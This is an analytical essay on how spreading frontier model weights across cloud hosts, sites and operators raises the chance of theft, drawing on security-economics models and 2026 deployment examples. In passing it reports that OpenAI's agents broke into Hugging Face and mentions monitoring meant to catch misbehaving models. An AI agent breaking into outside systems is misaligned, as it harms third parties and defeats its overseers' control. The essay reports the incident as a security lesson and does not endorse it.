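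The value of q may rise with n, because an operator that doubles its sites may have to hire more administrators. It also isn't always obvious what counts as a new operator. Azure-hosted Claude seems to add only sites, since Anthropic runs it, unless Microsoft's tools for managing the machines could expose the weights. In that case all the Azure sites would share the weakness, and the formula should treat Microsoft as at least part of a new operator. The same goes for G42 at Stargate UAE. If the UAE splits its campus into many data centers under G42, each additional one should add less risk than the first.

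Some weaknesses affect every operator at once. The developer's own engineers can reach the original file, and a flaw in a widely used chip could expose copies at several cloud companies. If these weaknesses have a 2% chance of leading to a theft each year, the 5.8% in the table becomes 7.7%. The developer can't reduce that part of the risk by choosing its hosts more carefully.

### One weak site

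The last row of the table is the most relevant to a developer considering an unfamiliar host. It shows that a single site with a 5% risk of theft raises the overall chance of theft as much as about 100 ordinary sites.

The same arithmetic shows where to spend money on security. With the weak site included, halving r at the other 60 sites would lower the total by 1.4 points, while cutting the weak site's risk from 5% to 1% would lower it by 3.8 points. Sending nearly the same number of guards and inspectors to one site instead of 60 would also lower it by 3.8 points.

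### A thief who chooses the site

A capable thief looks for the easiest site, but the formulas treat theft as something that strikes sites by chance, like fire.

Suppose a serious attempt would succeed 2% of the time at each of 60 sites and 20% of the time at one more. A thief who knows this and can make only one attempt goes to the weakest site and has a 20% chance of success. Closing half of the well-protected sites, or opening another hundred like them, would not change that chance. In this case, a new site raises the chance of theft only if it is weaker than the weakest one already in use.

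The number of sites still matters to a thief who doesn't know which is weakest. Choosing at random among the 61 gives a success rate of only 2.3%, so here the number of good sites helps the developer by hiding the bad one. It helps the thief if failed attempts go unnoticed, since ten tries at 2% each give an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. More sites also make it likelier that a bad one exists. If one site in 20 has a serious gap, the chance that a developer has at least one such site is 23% with five sites and 95% with 60. (This assumes that gaps occur independently. An operator that inspects all its sites to the same standard should do better.)

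The weakest site depends on the attacker. A remote hacker would struggle to reach the isolated copy at Los Alamos, but a spy already working there might find it the easiest copy to steal. A single ranking of sites could therefore mislead a developer, so it needs to know its weakest site for each kind of attacker.

Protecting one site can also move the danger to another. Visible guards at one data center, for example, could send a thief to the next. A hidden alarm could instead discourage theft at every site, if thieves can't tell which sites have one. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) mentions research on a similar effect with LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Because any car might have one, the device also benefits owners who never bought it.

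Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* also includes a short model of a contest between a defender and an attacker. Each chooses how much effort to make, and the chance of a break-in depends on the difference between their efforts. If defending costs little compared with what the defender stands to lose, and attacking costs a lot compared with what the attacker stands to gain, the attacker gives up. In the reverse case, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

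A full copy of the weights is worth the same to a thief whichever site it comes from, but its theft would harm some hosts much less than others. Those hosts have much less reason to keep up with a determined attacker.

### Who bears the loss when a host underinvests?

Kunreuther and Heal studied why companies may spend too little on security when their safety depends on one another. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it usually accepts bags from other airlines without screening them again. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag that travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to the plane in London. Nobody inspected the bag in Frankfurt or London.

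In their numerical example, each of two airlines has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own bags if it doesn't screen them. An airline that doesn't screen also exposes the other to a 10% chance of the same loss, through bags transferred between them. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening reduces an airline's average loss by 200, which is more than it costs. If the other doesn't, screening reduces the average loss by only 180, because a transferred bomb might destroy the plane anyway. If each airline expects the other not to screen, neither will, and each will lose 280 on average when both could have screened for 185 each.

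Computer networks can be worse, because one unprotected machine may let an attacker into all the others. If each of the other n − 1 machines is unprotected and has a chance t of passing on an attack, the added risk to a protected machine is 1 − (1 − t)^(n−1), which has the same form as the formula for independent sites. With the airline numbers and ten computers, protection worth 200 to an isolated owner is worth only 77 when the other nine are unprotected. With 50 computers, it is worth about 1.

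Hosts of the same model depend on one another in a similar way. Amazon can't stop someone from stealing Claude's weights from Google, and a host that expects the weights to leak elsewhere has less reason to spend money guarding its own copy.

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a company that fails to protect itself suffers the loss, whereas a host is guarding another company's property. Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of harm, of which the host would bear $500 million through lost sales and contract penalties. A measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 1% to 0.5% is then worth $50 million a year overall but only $2.5 million to the host. If the measure costs $10 million a year, the host has no financial reason to buy it.

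Cloud companies have other reasons to invest in security. A publicized theft could drive away customers who have nothing to do with AI. The guards and login checks that protect Claude also protect those customers' data and, at Google, the company's own Gemini models. Cloud companies are therefore more likely to underinvest in measures that mainly protect weights, such as a strict limit on how fast data can leave a group of AI servers.

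Varian explains why the least motivated party can matter so much by comparing security to a city wall whose strength depends on its lowest point. No builder gains by making one section higher than the lowest, so the builder with the smallest benefit relative to cost determines how safe the city is. Adding builders doesn't weaken the wall if they are all alike, but if their costs differ, a larger group is likely to include someone with higher costs, which lowers the wall. Varian calculates that the best height for everyone depends on the builders' average cost, while the height they choose depends on the highest cost.

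This suggests that a developer should pay the host with the highest security costs to do more. A small foreign data center that can't justify an expensive security measure might adopt it if OpenAI or Anthropic shared the bill, and that could protect the weights better than spending more on a data center in Ohio. The comparison to a wall is imperfect because a high section still protects against attackers who can't reach the low one.

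A developer also decides who receives the weights, a power the airlines lacked. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't. A developer can withhold a model until a host accepts inspections, and Anthropic already requires its partners to have controls equivalent to its own. The threat to withhold a model is weaker against a host that also supplies much of the developer's computing power or investment.

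Hosts would have a stronger reason to prevent thefts if they had to pay for them, but someone would have to prove where each theft happened. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed many months of forensic work to trace the Pan Am bag. A stolen file may contain no sign of which site it came from. A developer could put a different watermark in each operator's copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar marks for openly published models, but says that making them survive changes to the model is an unsolved problem, so a careful thief might remove the watermark.

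Full compensation can also make the developer careless. Varian shows that strict liability, where one party pays regardless of the cause, doesn't generally work when security depends on the weakest party. If Amazon had to repay Anthropic for every theft, Anthropic would have less reason to protect its own administrators' accounts. He recommends a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less care than a set standard. In contracts with hosts, that standard could be a list of security controls that an independent inspector can check.

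Neither kind of contract covers harm to outsiders, such as the victims of cyberattacks that use a stolen model. Kunreuther and Heal argue that such harm can justify regulation. They give the example of building codes, because a collapsing building also harms people other than its owner.

### Which inputs could anyone estimate?

The numbers of operators and sites are the easiest inputs to obtain. A developer can ask each operator for a list of its sites, and developers that signed the EU's code of practice have agreed to keep such a list. Public region lists give only a rough count.

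Knowing how many people could steal the weights would help estimate q and r. In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for that number. In the letter, included in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), they ask how many people have "direct or indirect privileged access" to model weights or closely related assets, how that number has changed, and whether each company believes it can robustly secure its weights against Chinese attackers. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes the version sent to Amazon's chief executive, in which the senators ask how the company vets and monitors staff with privileged access. The companies don't appear to have published their answers.

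A count of people doesn't give the chance of theft, because most of them will never try to steal anything. Records of attempts would help more. Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House China committee, requested them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the autumn of 2026. He asked about every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get the companies' weights illegally, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Amazon and Microsoft weren't among the five, although either could know about attempts on its own sites that the developers never heard of.

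Developers could also hire people to try to break in. This works well for finding particular flaws but poorly for measuring small probabilities. If 20 realistic attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 failed attempts, and the result would apply only to attackers no more skilled than the testers. Few hosts would agree to that many tests, especially at military sites.

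The hardest input to estimate is how often serious attackers will try. Habryka's 6% is a rare published guess, and it covers only thefts by Amazon, Google or Microsoft themselves. Governments know more about foreign spies' plans, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the same access to classified intelligence about threats.

Companies have good reasons to keep their own estimates private. In the earlier example, a thief choosing among 61 sites at random had a 2.3% chance of success, and a published ranking would raise it to 20%. A cloud company that admitted to a 1% yearly chance of losing a customer's model might also lose business to a competitor that published nothing, even if the competitor's security was worse.

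Perhaps nobody has a good estimate to publish. The host knows who enters its buildings and logs in to its machines, the developer knows where it has sent the model, and intelligence agencies know something about who wants to steal it. Calculating q and r would require information from all three.

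## Does selling widely make large developers harder to secure?

Comparing developers does not require good estimates of the risk. One argument is that large developers are harder to secure than small ones because of the way they sell, and would remain so however careful they were.

The claim is that if two developers have equally capable models and spend the same amount on security, the one that places its weights with more hosts and operators, in more legal jurisdictions, is more likely to have them stolen.

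In this form, the claim is nearly true by arithmetic, because an extra operator or site usually adds some chance of theft and the same budget has to cover more places. The only exceptions are developers that sell widely without spreading copies of the weights, or that spend more on security because they sell more.

A developer's size makes its weights harder to protect only if it has to place copies with other parties to grow. Mistral was small when it gave model files to early customers, and one of those files leaked. Google is one of the largest companies in the world, but it mostly runs Gemini on its own machines.

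### Why developers end up on several platforms

OpenAI's recent history suggests that growth pushes a developer onto more platforms. Until 2026, Microsoft was the only outside cloud company selling its closed models. In April, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff that this partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many was Amazon Bedrock. Businesses bring in 40% of OpenAI's revenue, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says Microsoft has ‘limited our ability’ to build customer base*. Dresser called demand since the deal with Amazon "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). A sales chief has reason to talk up demand, but OpenAI's models went on sale on Bedrock within two months.

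These customers could buy directly from OpenAI, but many prefer their existing cloud because it already handles their logins, networks and compliance rules. Microsoft lists these among the things that often slow AI projects down.

Other customers care about where their data goes. Sondre (2026), in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, asked on Microsoft's support forum when Claude would run on Azure's European machines, as it already did on Amazon's and Google's. That post and the Dutch bank's decision to bar Claude on Foundry are anecdotes, and prices are better evidence. Both Amazon and Microsoft charge 10% more for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, when processing stays in the United States. They would be unlikely to offer this option at a higher price if few customers wanted it.

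Once a model is on a platform, the host's promises to customers make the model harder to withdraw. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives September 8, 2027 as the earliest date Bedrock will retire the model. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* gives April 7, 2027 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Anthropic has since released three newer Mythos models, so the old one may stay on Bedrock long after most customers have stopped needing it. Amazon also has a financial tie to OpenAI, in which it has announced a $50 billion investment.

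However, a developer can cut off customers everywhere if it has to. In June 2026, a US export control order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it couldn't check nationality in real time. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the suspension of Fable 5 lasted about three weeks and ended on Anthropic's own products before it ended on the three clouds.

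The episode shows that contracts don't prevent a quick shutdown, at least when a government orders it. It is weaker evidence about the weights themselves, because blocking customers doesn't delete any files and Anthropic didn't say whether the cloud companies had to remove their copies. The cloud companies may well have kept them, since Anthropic wanted to restore service on the clouds as quickly as possible.

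There is less evidence on whether developers can inspect their hosts. AWS shuts developers out of the accounts where Bedrock keeps their models, and no developer has published an audit of a host. Contracts could still give developers undisclosed inspection rights.

The last part of the case is that each new model needs protection at every site from the day it arrives. OpenAI found this difficult even on systems it controls. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it raised the security requirements for its research machines and reviewed the jobs running on them one at a time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of jobs were still paused in mid-August.

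A developer that sells widely has to get comparable upgrades from the other companies that run its models, and it may have little time to do so. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and Microsoft began offering it to selected customers the same day. Five days later, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced it for Amazon's customers. The hosts had presumably been preparing for weeks, but they had a launch date to meet as well as a security standard.

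### What large developers have in their favor

The main objection to the structural claim is that a cloud company may guard machines better than an AI developer does. Amazon has spent years building hardware and software that keep its own staff out, while outsiders put the leading developers at only SL2 or SL3 on RAND's security scale. OpenAI has acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident revealed vulnerabilities in its training and testing systems.

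This objection is strong when a cloud company's data center replaces a less secure one, but resale usually doesn't replace anything. Amazon's copy of Astra exists alongside the copies that OpenAI keeps for its own service, so a thief who finds OpenAI less secure can still steal the weights there. To benefit from Amazon's better security, OpenAI would have to close weaker sites of its own and serve those customers from Amazon's.

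Small developers rely on cloud companies too, since almost any developer that can't afford its own data centers has to rent machines. A small developer that rents from Amazon and sells only its own service doesn't have to trust Bedrock's software staff, Google or Microsoft, but it still has to trust Amazon's guards and technicians. Selling widely therefore adds less risk than a comparison with a developer guarding its own building would suggest.

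Revenue also pays for security. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of powerful models uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and the company could absorb both that expense and weeks of delay. A small developer would struggle to do the same. This monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving models, not to protect weights, so it shows only that OpenAI can pay for expensive safeguards. No developer publishes what it spends on protecting its weights.

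A large developer should get more from some of its security spending. If it designs a secure loading program for its weights, it can reuse much of that program at every site with similar hardware, so the cost per site falls as it expands. But a developer with more revenue usually has more valuable models, and more people will try to steal them.

A large developer also has more power to bargain with a host, and there is some evidence of what that power can achieve. Anthropic operates Claude itself on Microsoft's machines, so it can sell through Foundry without giving Microsoft's software staff control of the model. OpenAI's model came to Bedrock with automated safeguards that detect misuse and can stop it. These safeguards operate inside Amazon's service, according to HKU SPACE's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of AWS's launch announcement.

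Neither example is an audit or special hardware for protecting weights, the concessions that would matter most against theft. A host that is also an investor in the developer or a main supplier of its computing power also has bargaining power.

The most convincing of these objections is that a developer can sell through a platform while still running the model itself. The hosting options on Foundry show that broad sales don't have to create new operators. The argument from revenue could be just as important, but there is no public evidence to test it.

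### Where Mythos Preview and Astra went

If large developers had to sell widely, they would offer every model in the same places. The most capable models of 2026 are a good test of this, because their developers considered them unusually dangerous.

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through a program to secure critical software. It gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). They could use the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. AWS limited it to approved organizations and a single Region, Northern Virginia (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud vice president, announced a private preview for selected customers, and Microsoft listed the model with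 similar restrictions (*Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, 2026).

OpenAI sold Astra to far more customers. On Bedrock, customers can call it from 17 Regions, but AWS offers to keep all processing local only in Oregon. In the other American Regions and Canada, they can choose routing within the United States or worldwide, and in the remaining 12 they can choose only worldwide routing. Microsoft opened access gradually, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), updated on September 14, describes the model as generally available.

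| Platform | Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Approved organizations | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | Approved organizations, in Northern Virginia only | Customers in 17 Regions, with local processing only in Oregon |
| Google Vertex AI | Private preview for selected customers | Not announced |
| Microsoft Foundry | Approved organizations, apparently on Anthropic's infrastructure | Selected customers at first, then general; global or US processing |

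Mythos Preview is evidence for both sides of the argument. Anthropic had only about 50 organizations to serve and could surely have served them all itself. It still offered the model on three clouds, which suggests that customers' existing platforms strongly influence where a model is offered, even when the developer is trying to be careful. (The cloud companies were also partners in the program, and may have wanted to use the model on their own systems.) But the number of sites was small. AWS names one Region where Mythos Preview can run, compared with 20 for Claude Opus 5.

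There were probably fewer operators than platforms, too. Amazon presumably ran the copy in Northern Virginia. Claude on Foundry still ran on Anthropic's infrastructure that April, so listing the model shouldn't have given Microsoft a copy. Google didn't specify in its announcement who would run the model on its platform.

Anthropic still treats its models differently. In late November 2026, Fable and Mythos on Foundry still ran only on Anthropic's own infrastructure, although Fable 5 had been on sale since June. Anthropic aims to end this difference eventually.

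Astra shows how a developer that wants many customers could sell through all 17 Regions and keep the weights in two or three of them. The United States is the only country where AWS clearly commits to running Astra, though it may run it in many. Worldwide routing doesn't require a local copy and is the cheapest option, so customers have no financial reason to insist on a local copy.

So developers choose the number of sites model by model, and often country by country. None of these companies has said that preventing theft was the reason. A shortage of chips, a cautious launch or worries about misuse would produce the same pattern.

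### Did stricter rules for Astra apply to hosts?

OpenAI tightened the protection of Astra's weights before releasing the model because it was skilled at hacking. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced stronger encryption and other protections for the weights in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI later rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the top level in its safety policy.

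These measures seem to have been for OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, mentions encrypting checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, as a step to secure "internal development and deployment". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company limits outgoing data, runs a program against insider threats and monitors specifically for attempts to copy weights out. Its discussion of these controls doesn't mention Amazon or Microsoft, or set any conditions for a host.

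OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, set out what the model needed before it could go on sale. It covered safeguards against misuse by customers and unauthorized actions by Astra itself, but did not discuss theft of the model from a host. OpenAI publicly offered security rules only to outside organizations testing the model, and it called those controls "recommended".

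It is therefore unknown whether the stricter rules for weights covered the copies at Amazon and Microsoft, although the safeguards against misuse did apply to Amazon's Bedrock service.

OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it set no conditions. OpenAI says the system card summarizes its safeguards and leaves out details useful to attackers, and its contracts with hosts are private. Amazon might also have met the new standard already. But OpenAI stopped its own staff from working with Astra on machines that weren't secure enough, and customers and regulators can't tell whether it held its hosts to the same rule.

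If the extra protection on OpenAI's own systems didn't extend to outside hosts, it would do much less to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief who couldn't get past it could try a host that kept the old standard.

### Later or weaker models at less trusted sites

A developer that can't bring every host up to its own security standard could send its best model only to the sites it trusts most. Other sites would get the model some months later, or a weaker one. A theft there would do less damage because better models would already be on the market.

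There are already differences of this kind, though not necessarily for this reason. In August 2026, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced two OpenAI models for AWS's US government Regions but didn't mention Sol, the most capable model in the family. Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, which had gone on general sale on Bedrock 12 weeks earlier, so government customers were about three months behind in model capability.

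AWS didn't say why it left Sol out. Fear of theft is an unlikely reason, because government Regions are probably among Amazon's better-guarded sites. A developer that ranked sites by security might well send its best models there first. The example shows that customers will accept a weaker model when they need a particular kind of site.

The benefit of a delay depends on how quickly a model becomes less valuable to a thief and how weak the site's security is. Suppose a site has a 5% yearly chance of theft, and a theft during a model's first three months would do $10 billion of harm. Keeping the model off the site for those months avoids a roughly 1.25% chance of that harm, or $125 million on average. The delay is worthwhile for society if it costs less than that in profit, but it may not be worthwhile for the developer, because part of the harm would fall on other people. At a well-guarded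 site with a 0.05% yearly chance of theft, the same delay would avoid only $1.25 million of harm on average.

No developer has published how much it lost in sales by holding a model back, but the losses could be large on a shared platform. Axios points out that Bedrock gives customers access to all the major AI models. A bank that can't get Astra there can switch to a Claude model without changing cloud providers, and it may not switch back when Astra arrives. A developer would lose less from a delay when selling directly to customers, and less still if competitors delayed their models too.

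Developers sometimes give up sales for safety. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards cybersecurity customers as a critical source of revenue, yet at launch it limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company accepted that this would also delay some legitimate work on finding and fixing flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

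That restriction limits customers but does little against theft. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate a security flaw) under the ordinary settings and 92% under the settings for trusted defenders. OpenAI describes these as different access settings and doesn't mention a second set of weights. If there is only one set, a thief could get the full abilities from a site that serves only ordinary customers. A developer that wants to reduce the damage from a theft has to keep the weights off the site or send a model that never had those abilities.

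Delaying delivery also stops helping if hosts never delete old models. A host that receives each model six months late but keeps it for years will hold several at once, and the newest may still be dangerous. The developer and host would need to agree on a deletion date as well as a delivery date.

### A broad seller, a narrow seller and Google

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that sells widely. Claude runs on three clouds and three families of chips, and Anthropic has to secure its weights against flaws in all of them.

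Until June 2026, OpenAI sold its models much less widely. Microsoft was its only outside cloud operator, though OpenAI had also installed a model at Los Alamos. According to Dresser, OpenAI lost business customers by having only one outside cloud operator, and it chose to add Amazon.

Google runs Gemini mostly in its own cloud. It can have as many sites as a developer that sells widely, without adding another company's staff and software at each one. It can also inspect those sites without asking permission and tighten its rules for a new model without renegotiating with a host.

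| | Anthropic | OpenAI until June 2026 | Google, for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model for cloud customers? | Anthropic, Amazon and Google | OpenAI and Microsoft | Mostly Google |
| Can the developer inspect the main sites freely? | Only as its hosts allow | Only as its hosts allow | Yes |
| How can it limit the spread of a new model? | Choose platforms, Regions and who operates | Choose what to give Microsoft, within the terms of their deal | Choose its own sites, and what to sell for customers' premises |
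| What is its particular weakness? | Several operators, each with its own software | Dependence on one outside operator | A very large workforce inside the same company |

The made-up values from the theft formulas illustrate how much selling widely could raise the risk. A developer with three outside operators, 60 sites and a 2% yearly chance of theft through its own weaknesses would face a total yearly chance of 7.7%. With one outside operator, 20 sites and the same 2%, a narrower seller would face 3.9%. If the narrower seller's own security were worse, with a 5.9% chance of theft instead of 2%, its total would also be 7.7%.

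That is a large difference in security, but not implausible between a rich company and a small one. So a small developer isn't necessarily safer, even if it sells through a single cloud. If the broad seller removed all of its own weaknesses, though, its hosts would still leave it with a 5.8% chance of theft, above the narrow seller's 3.9%. To get below 5.8%, it would have to improve security at its hosts or use fewer of them.

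A developer like Google, with 60 sites of its own and no outside operator, would face a 4.9% risk on the same assumptions. The 2% assumed for the developer's own weaknesses may be too low here, because its own employees run the data centers. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's confidential files for about a year, was a Google engineer.

Google could also lose its advantage by selling Gemini to run in customers' own buildings. Putting a model in one building with a 5% yearly chance of theft would raise Google's total chance of theft from 4.9% to about 9.7%, higher than that of the broad seller with three outside operators.
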